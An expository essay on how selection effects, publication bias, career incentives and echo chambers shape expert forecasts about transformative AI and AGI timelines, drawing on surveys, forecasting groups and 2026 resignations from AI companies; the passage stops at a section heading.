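# Selection effects and echo chambers in the debate about transformative AI

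## What is the debate over transformative AI about, and who are the two sides?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Computer scientists, company executives, economists and philosophers disagree about whether such AI is coming, how soon, and what it would do to people. Governments write policy and investors commit money based on forecasts that nobody can yet check. Neither the people who make these forecasts nor those who think they are wrong are a random sample of the people who could assess the question. Both groups chose the subject, stayed with it and mostly talk to others who did the same, so it is fair to ask how much the agreement within each group proves.

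### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, originally defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The foundation Open Philanthropy was then deciding what to fund. Because this definition leaves much to judgment, he added three more specific conditions, any one of which would probably be enough. First, AI could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. Second, it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Third, a technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition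 itself. A system would not need to be conscious to qualify, and it could have large gaps in its abilities if it were strong enough in a few important fields. Even so, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work," while Google DeepMind refers to "most cognitive tasks." *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls such company definitions political instruments. A system can meet one definition and fail another, which is why *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats the concept as contested and says more evidence about capabilities probably won't settle its meaning. When a research team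 claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model, critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted.

Part of the trouble is that the term AGI now refers to both the breadth and the level of a system's abilities. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, explains that a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges by breadth and thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed the idea before companies took it up, thinks today's models still fall short because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg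 Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there," and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. The early AGI researchers expected it to come after AGI, though many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

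A person's "timelines" are their forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, and they depend heavily on which target the forecaster has in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND that language models drafted and the named authors checked, gives an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so a good part of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

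Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that forecasters often merge. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then companies build it into products and workplaces start using it. Finally, productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states begin to shift measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could therefore both be right. Clearer definitions would not end the dispute, though, because Sarma and colleagues also found people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, who reach very different conclusions.

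The AI of December 2026 is far ahead of the systems that much of the older literature discusses. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists this among the year's results, along with thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI systems found in widely used software. He also cites measurements showing that the length of the software tasks the best systems complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. The AGI Society reports that in September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow; an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra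 then formalized and verified it. Abilities remain uneven. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer, and 59.3 percent on a test called Agents' Last Exam.

### Two disputes that people run together

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a short statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, and many leading researchers signed it. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who work in political science at Georgetown University, use the episode to show that such a summary leaves out two disagreements among experts. Experts disagree about whether AGI would be a catastrophe or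 a blessing and, less visibly, about whether AI will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini set the first dispute aside and study the second, because a transformation has to happen before it can be good or bad.

The two sides have been called "transformationalists" and "skeptics." The more familiar word "enthusiast" is a poor name for the first side, because it includes people who fear AI. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone," as typical of writers who treat AGI as something more than a technology. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to start the current boom, quit Google in 2023 over his fears about AI and signed the extinction statement. Andreessen dismisses people with Hinton's worries as naive or self-interested, but both men are transformationalists because they expect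 AI to change the world enormously. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed."

A skeptic does not necessarily dislike AI, either. Someone may doubt that AI will remake society and still find it useful, or still fear it. The claim that the question of transformation comes first needs a qualification, because some dangers can arise without a transformation. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of AGI could still do serious harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

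### Transformationalists and skeptics, strong and weak

Fisher and Severini also divide each camp by how much uncertainty people admit. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that humanity was heading for a "Singularity," a point at which technological progress outpaces human understanding, and that we could be more certain of this outcome than of how we would get there. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, made the best-known argument. He says that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, forming an S-curve, but that each technology builds on the one before, so successive curves get steeper and progress as a whole stays exponential. He expects the Singularity in the mid-2040s. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whose 2023 book discusses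 the risks at length, are also strong transformationalists.

Weak transformationalists think the transformation is likely, or at least likely enough to plan for. Bostrom thought it depended on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, both of which he considered probable but not certain. Karnofsky was even more cautious, estimating in 2016 that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

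The skeptics are less of a camp, since they arrived at their doubts separately and often for incompatible reasons. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast technology over the long run but expect a different result. The clearest example is Theodore Modis, whose early data Kurzweil used. He reads the same history as the middle of one large S-curve that is due to flatten. Strong skeptics think that long-range forecasts of this kind mean little, or that nearer questions deserve the effort. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Margaret Boden as a strong skeptic, and they find the economist Daron Acemoglu close to her because he deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. "Strong" therefore describes great confidence in a forecast when applied to transformationalists, but mostly a refusal to make one when applied to skeptics.

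Both kinds of curve-fitting have produced poor forecasts. The historian Henry Adams, a forerunner of the Singularity idea, extrapolated from coal output and expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90. He had presented the figure as notional, but the error shows how much such forecasts depend on the assumed ceiling.

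Fisher and Severini trace the split between the camps to three questions that, in their view, technical knowledge cannot settle.

The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognize it if it did. The philosopher John Searle argued that intelligence depends on features of living things that a machine lacks. Bostrom's side replies that transistors work tens of millions of times faster than neurons, so a machine mind, if possible at all, would not share the limits of a biological one. Searle's argument does not rule out transformative AI, because Karnofsky defines it by its effects on the world. A machine that did the work of scientists would meet that definition even if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

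The second question is how far back to look and how far ahead to predict. Kurzweil plots his trend from the Big Bang onward. Most economists and historians distrust patterns drawn over such long spans and work on a scale of decades. People who disagree about this will not be persuaded by each other's charts, because they disagree about which evidence is relevant.

The third question is about the path of technology as a whole. Fisher and Severini express it simply, using *B* for the growth of bottlenecks, the problems that hold up progress, and *I* for the growth of innovations that clear them.

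- If *B* > *I*, each advance costs more than the last and progress stagnates.
- If *B* = *I*, it continues at a roughly steady rate.
- If *B* < *I*, each innovation makes the next one cheaper, and progress compounds toward a Singularity.

Skeptics can point to a 2020 economics study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Transformationalists answer with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI, so progress accelerates.

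Fisher and Severini conclude that such questions may never be fully answerable, and that transformationalists carry the heavier burden because they have to win all three. Both conclusions go somewhat too far. The heavier burden falls only on the strong version of the transformationalist view. Karnofsky's modest probability rested on there being many possible routes to transformative AI, several of which need neither a machine that matches the human mind nor a law of exponential progress. There are also now some measurements that bear on the third question. Williams cites a November 2026 assessment by the evaluation group METR, according to which Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with AI itself probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Fisher and Severini, writing in January 2025, did not have this kind of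 evidence, though it covers only one company's models on benchmarks and is far from showing an economy in which *I* outruns *B*.

Williams, a philosopher, also gives the most useful recent account of where the two sides stand. What he calls the "superintelligence perspective" consists of three claims. The first is that AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity took decades. A reader can accept the direction of change that each claim predicts without accepting its speed or scale.

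That is roughly what Williams's "responsible" skeptic does. This skeptic accepts that AI is improving fast and does not dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete, predict that progress is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce. But self-improvement may go more slowly than the other side expects, superintelligence may be patchier and less powerful, and society may change more gradually. One reason for these doubts is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and few claims are more extraordinary than that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years. On Fisher and Severini's grid this is weak skepticism, though it no longer includes Searle's objection and has little to do with Modis's curves. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan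 among those who hold this view, and he is broadly sympathetic to it himself. He concedes that he knows of no knockdown argument for it, so a responsible skeptic has to allow that the other side may be right.

Some people who are called skeptics reject the label. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which together with the scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known statement of the disagreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they tell readers not to consider them AI skeptics. They compare AI to electricity, expect it to have profound effects, and say their view could seem skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. They have a point that the label depends on whom they are compared with, since economists might well find their view bold. They are skeptics only in the sense that they doubt the transformation will be as fast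 as their opponents expect.

### Selection effects, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or arguments we observe did not reach us at random. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen (2020) gives the example of someone who believes the Paleo diet is the best diet and chooses a circle of trusted peers because they share that belief. Their agreement is almost no evidence for or against the diet, even if each member reached the belief independently, because the rule for choosing members guaranteed that they would agree.

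The same worry applies to forecasts about AI. Karnofsky suspected in 2016 that researchers who answer surveys about advanced AI lean toward early dates, since those willing to engage with the question may be unusually enthusiastic. Fisher and Severini make the same criticism of the surveys Bostrom relied on, one of which had a response rate of 31 percent.

Selection determines who is in a group, which is separate from what the members then hear and whom they believe. People tend to use "bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably for the latter. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have defined the two terms in many ways, so their findings are inconsistent and sometimes can't be compared. The philosopher Nguyen distinguishes the terms more clearly.

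An epistemic bubble is a group that does not hear outside voices, and it can form without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from a circle of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about everything new in opera, ballet and avant-garde art, but he might miss that his country was sliding into fascism. Each professor is trustworthy, but the network as a whole covers too little. The members also hear their own opinions repeated so often that they become too confident in them. Exposure to the missing facts and arguments can correct this, because nobody has taught the members to distrust outsiders.

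An echo chamber is a group that hears outside voices but has learned to distrust them. Nguyen's main example is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, as described by the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream press as a whole, gave familiar words private meanings, and explained every opposing view in a way that made the people who held it seem dishonest. Exposure to outside views can then backfire, because if a leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, each denial confirms the prediction and raises the leader's standing. So two opposed groups may read each other and still be echo chambers. Some media researchers found that liberals and conservatives visit much the same news sites and concluded that echo chambers do not exist. Nguyen replies that their data are evidence only against bubbles, which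 are groups that don't hear outside voices.

Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. Nguyen observes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to believe that most people around him were corrupt and trying to mislead him. Nobody can check every field personally, so everyone relies on rough rules about whom to believe. An echo chamber misuses those rules by applying them to outsiders merely because they are outsiders. To tell justified distrust from an echo chamber, one has to ask whether the outsiders have earned the distrust.

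The remedy for an echo chamber is to rebuild trust first and offer new facts second. Nguyen gives the example of Derek Black, who was raised to lead the American white nationalist movement and had a following on its radio as a teenager. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, repeatedly invited Black to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, then began to doubt the beliefs learned growing up, and spent years rebuilding a view of the world. One case cannot show how often this method works, and Nguyen leaves open how anyone could reliably cultivate that kind of trust.

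## Who chooses to write about transformative AI?

People who write about transformative AI decide for themselves whether to enter the field, whether to publish and when to leave. This self-selection can shift the average opinion that reaches the public even if no individual reasons badly or changes their mind.

### Entry

People rarely build a career on something they expect to fail. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of human-level AI, examines how this affects those forecasts in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. The group assumes that a person's timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. If people who are optimistic, in the sense of expecting AI soon whether or not it would be welcome, are more likely to become AI researchers, the field's average forecast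 will be earlier than the one randomly chosen people would give after learning the same facts. The same selection then happens within the field, because a researcher who thinks human-level AI is feasible soon has more reason to specialize in AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the forecasts of everyone who might have joined the field follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 2070 and a standard deviation of 20 years. If only the tenth of people with the earliest dates join, the field's average forecast is 2035. The people who stay out average 2074, which is close to the average for the whole population, so nearly all of the distortion is in the small group that outsiders consult as experts.

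Real sorting is looser than this, because people also choose careers for the salary, for the talent they happen to have, or by accident. Let *r* be the correlation between a person's optimism about timelines and their inclination to enter the field. If both follow a bell curve and the most inclined tenth join, their average forecast is

2070 − (*r* × 1.755 × 20)

The figure 1.755 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the top tenth of a bell curve and its middle. The formula gives 2035 again with *r* = 1 and about 2052 with *r* = 0.5, so even fairly loose sorting moves the average by about 18 years.

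In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts looked for this pattern in a collection of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Among the predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers, 2031 for the 6 futurists and 2101 for the 6 other people. Katja Grace (2015) adds in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85 percent of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI before the median AI researcher did.

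These groups are very small, and the classification was rough. A colleague of Grace's classified people using his own knowledge and some web searches, and he probably already knew some of their dates. The 18-year gap between the AGI and AI researchers happens to match the looser version of the example, so moderate sorting would be enough to produce such a gap, but other things could too.

Expertise is the most important alternative to selection. AGI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner because they are closer to the work and can see what others can't yet. They may also be falling for the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Grace asked whether the spread of dates could distinguish these explanations. The planning fallacy should shorten all the waiting times in proportion, selection should make the AGI researchers resemble the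 most optimistic AI researchers, and expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. With so little data, all three fit about equally well. Grace still found it hard to imagine that selection played no part, which seems right. The explanation matters because outsiders should give the AGI researchers' dates extra weight if the gap comes from expertise, but should assume later dates if it comes from selection.

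AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could explain the differences, and concludes that selection probably accounts for at most the gap between the groups, which is about two decades for AGI researchers. The selection effect could be larger than the gap, however, if knowing more about AI makes people more cautious and so offsets part of it. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers, which is some evidence against strong sorting into the field as a whole. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment, because a forecast from an explicit procedure that others can check depends less on the temperament of whoever ran it.

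Asking forecasters instead of AI researchers does not remove the problem. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, compares the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving. The superforecasters in the table below are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

| Group | When asked | 25% chance by | How people came to be in the group |
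|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2025 | 2026 | They run companies that are trying to build it |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website | 2025 | 2027 | They volunteered, and seem unusually interested in AI |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | 2023 | about 2029 | Strong forecasting record, plus an interest in AI |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | They had published in AI |
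| Superforecasters in a 2022 study | 2022 | 2047 | Strong record on political events |

The group with the least connection to AI gave by far the latest date. It was also the only group to answer before ChatGPT came out, and the definitions of AGI differed. The superforecasters also knew less about AI, and some of their predictions about the growth of computing power for training soon proved wrong. The table is therefore consistent with selection by interest, but differences in knowledge and timing could also explain the pattern.

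### Publicity

Among people who already have a view on when AI will arrive, those who expect it soon are more likely to say so publicly. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has a more urgent reason to discuss its effects on society than someone who expects it in a century. Publishers probably also prefer more alarming books.

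The way people collect predictions can add to this bias. Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of the MIRI collection listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" does not name a year in which AI arrives. A careful researcher can correct that mistake, but a subtler version is harder to fix. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will have reason to describe it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books will find only the early ones.

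One of these mechanisms also favors skeptics. People tend to say what they think others don't already believe, so AI Impacts expects people to publish unusually late dates as well as unusually early ones. Someone who thinks AI will be a fairly important technology that spreads at a normal speed has the least new to say. This could make the public debate look more polarized than opinion among people who know the subject.

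The choice to speak publicly seems to have a modest effect on the median predicted date. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the surveys gave somewhat later dates, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate. Surveys should be less prone to this bias because answering one takes little effort, the answers are usually anonymous, and most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) puts the bias from publicity at under a decade, compared with around two decades from asking unusually optimistic groups.

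Newspapers can also confuse the different dates a forecaster gives. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others compared the forecasters' old modal date with their new median. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. When a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities, the median comes after the mode, so the comparison made the change in the forecast look bigger than it was. The forecasters accepted some responsibility because they had not reported their old medians prominently. An early modal year makes a vivid story, but readers can easily mistake it for the year by which the forecasters think AI will probably have arrived.

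A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people should plan for short timelines because their work would make more difference in that case. The commenter reasons that less would change before the plan had to work and that the danger would be greater. This is a good reason to give early dates extra attention, but it doesn't make them more probable. A reader who sees mostly discussion of early dates could easily mistake that attention for evidence that they are likely.

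The Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007, is a more personal explanation for early dates. It holds that people predict exciting technologies for about the end of their own lives, in time to be saved by them. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that the computer scientist Pattie Maes plotted public predictions of when people would upload their minds to computers against the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. The dates matched, but nobody kept her data. If the law held for human-level AI, older people would give much shorter waiting times than younger ones. In the MIRI collection, the correlation between age and waiting time was −0.017, practically zero. The law might still hold for uploading, which would save a person from death more directly, but this kind of wishful thinking does not seem to explain early dates for AI.

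Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had already tested the law with an earlier version of the same collection. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. For their main result, they reduced 95 predictions of human-level AI to a single year each and compared the 62 from experts with the 33 from non-experts. In both groups, a similar share of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction (21 of 62 for experts and 13 of 33 for non-experts). Armstrong and Sotala concluded from this similarity that expertise added nothing to a forecast. The result would also have counted against the selection argument, which implies that people in the field should give earlier dates than people outside it.

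The comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at their prediction, in which 62 entries were labeled "expert authority." That label covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who gave an argument or a model were counted as non-experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

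Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field. This time 54 percent of the AGI researchers' dates fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group gave dates more than 75 years away, but only 8 percent of the AGI researchers did. The groups differ in the direction that selection would produce, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse." The faulty column did not affect the original paper's other main finding, that experts disagree enormously and their predictions are often fifty years apart.

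### Money and jobs

Armstrong and Sotala also mention a career motive for predicting that AI will arrive in about twenty years. The date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but the researcher will retire before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. Since 2012, the financial stakes have grown far beyond research careers.

In September 2026, Beatrice Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares in such a company become richer if investors believe that AI will transform the economy. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders' forecasts are easy to dismiss because they also need to raise money, but that these leaders see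 the next generation of systems before anyone else. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims against other evidence rather than dismiss them.

Equity also explains some of the employees' statements better than others. It gives them a reason to say that AI will be powerful and to believe that their own company should build it, but much less reason to say that the product might kill everyone. Nolan reports that, just before the planned share sale, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent. A company hoping to reassure investors and regulators would surely find another way to advertise how powerful its product is, although a cynic could still read such warnings as advertising.

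Outside the companies, much of the funding comes from philanthropists. Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Karnofsky defined transformative AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the largest survey of AI researchers' timelines. A researcher who depends on such grants might hesitate to conclude that the subject deserves less attention. But the work these groups have published shows that funding does not determine their conclusions. AI Impacts, which led that survey, also argued that experts' dates are probably too early, and a MIRI researcher co-wrote the paper that found experts' predictions no better than anyone else's. Most of the evidence on selection among transformationalists comes from people in their own circle.

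Skeptics also have a market. When the news is full of predictions that AGI is near, a book arguing that the industry is selling nonsense is surprising, which publishers like, and a newsletter that debunks new claims has plenty of material. Subscribers who paid for skepticism may not want to read that a product works. AI Impacts applies the same reasoning about publicity to predictions of early dates, and the effect on skeptics is no better measured. Skeptics don't always follow this incentive. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book and a newsletter called *AI Snake Oil*, but in 2025 they gave the newsletter the much less catchy name *AI as Normal Technology*.

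A career in AI can also lead someone to doubt the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, gives himself as an example in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He writes that he long minimized his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He changed course only after ChatGPT appeared. He also has a stake in his current position, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and it needs to hire researchers.

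### Exit

People who stay at an organization for years have repeatedly decided not to leave. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined from OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to his resignation note, reproduced in Andy Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not on a safety team. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, explained in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was joining METR because he thought outside checks were essential.

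The following month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they worried that former colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns. Here, the company chose who left. The firings could also lead remaining employees to decide that speaking to outside experts has become too risky.

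On October 8, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources that only insiders have, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He invited those who left to join efforts like his own.

If many people accept that invitation, the companies' average opinion will shift even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 300 think the work is recklessly dangerous. If 100 of them resign and nobody else does, that share falls from 30 percent to about 22 percent. A later staff survey would seem to show growing confidence.

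Some worried employees stayed at AI companies through the autumn's departures. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning and stayed, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports Marks as saying that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. That may be because they know more, but it could also be because people who joined early were probably worried to begin with. Benton notes that Hubinger was working on these dangers almost a decade ago, long before language models made anyone rich.

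Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but disagree about what a worried person should do. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are locked in a race, because they believe that no competitor would act as responsibly. Bengio quotes him describing an atmosphere of near-resignation, in which people keep their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Whether someone leaves therefore probably depends more on whether they accept this argument for continuing to build AI than on how dangerous they think it is. As those who reject the argument leave, agreement with it inside the companies becomes weaker evidence that it is correct. Meanwhile, groups outside the companies gain some of the most worried insiders. Benton and Bengio, for example, now work at organizations whose purpose is to assess or reduce the risk.

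Leaving an AI company also attracts attention. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public interest in AI risk after Coxon's announcement, and say that company leaders' calls for a slowdown then increased it. An employee who considers the same facts and decides to stay rarely makes the news, so the public hears more from those who leave. People can also stop taking part in the debate because its arguments do not convince them, a selection effect separate from employment.

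### Wide surveys as a remedy

The obvious way to reduce these effects is to ask a large group of people who did not volunteer an opinion. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did this in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the survey that gave median dates of 2047 for automating all tasks and 2116 for automating all jobs. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues. They found email addresses for about 20,000 people, and about 18,500 of the addresses worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 percent.

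With 85 percent not answering, people with strong views could still have dominated the responses. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving people reasons to take part that were unrelated to their opinions. They first offered $50 to one small test group and nothing to another. The paid group responded much more often, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," but it linked to their earlier surveys, so recipients could have learned more before deciding.

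They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Such differences distort a forecast only if the underrepresented people expect something different. Most of these traits had no clear connection with timelines, but respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outperform humans at every task about 11 years earlier than other respondents. If anything, the shortage of respondents from Asia would have made the survey's forecast date slightly too late.

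Grace and colleagues also asked how much thought respondents had given to the subject. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, and 10.3 percent said the same about their social effects. Enthusiasts would presumably have given higher figures. These checks cannot show what the non-respondents believed, but together they make it unlikely that people with a cause to promote dominated the results. The survey is much less useful against selection at entry, because everyone contacted had already chosen to work on AI. Sampling all published AI researchers dilutes the optimism of AGI specialists, but it leaves out the economists and historians who might doubt the whole field's expectations.

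The wording of the question would affect the forecasts even if the sample were perfect. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to estimate in how many years there would be a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of machines that outperform humans at every task. The other half estimated the chance of such machines within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both versions should logically produce the same forecast, but the first group put an even chance 17 years away, around 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, around 2057. The published median of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

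Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so selection cannot explain the difference. Changing the wording moved the answer by 17 years, about as much as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI collection. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a two-decade gap between groups as a sign of bias, especially when the groups answered different questions.

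The much larger gap between forecasts for automating all tasks and all jobs has appeared in all three surveys of the series, and Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. One possible cause is that different questions came before each forecast. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks.

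Small changes in wording had large effects on the answers, which suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out on the spot. This fits with the fact that few of them had thought hard about the timing. A survey that avoids enthusiasts will mostly reach people who have not studied the question, and their answers are less biased by prior commitments but also less stable. Averaging several wordings, as Grace and colleagues did, keeps any single wording from determining the result, but it cannot make up for respondents not having formed a forecast beforehand.

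## Why do most people who study the arguments closely come to accept them?

Most people who know the case for AI risk in detail, including the objections and the replies to them, accept a good part of it. This is at least partly because people who find the first few arguments weak usually stop there. People who worry about AI often ask skeptics whether they have engaged with the arguments. The agreement among those who have is some reason to ask, but it would be stronger evidence if a random group had heard the whole case and most had been convinced.

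Most writing on this problem concerns existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. The case for that risk depends on AI becoming very powerful, so much of the same reasoning applies to the dispute between transformationalists and skeptics.

### How the argument filter works

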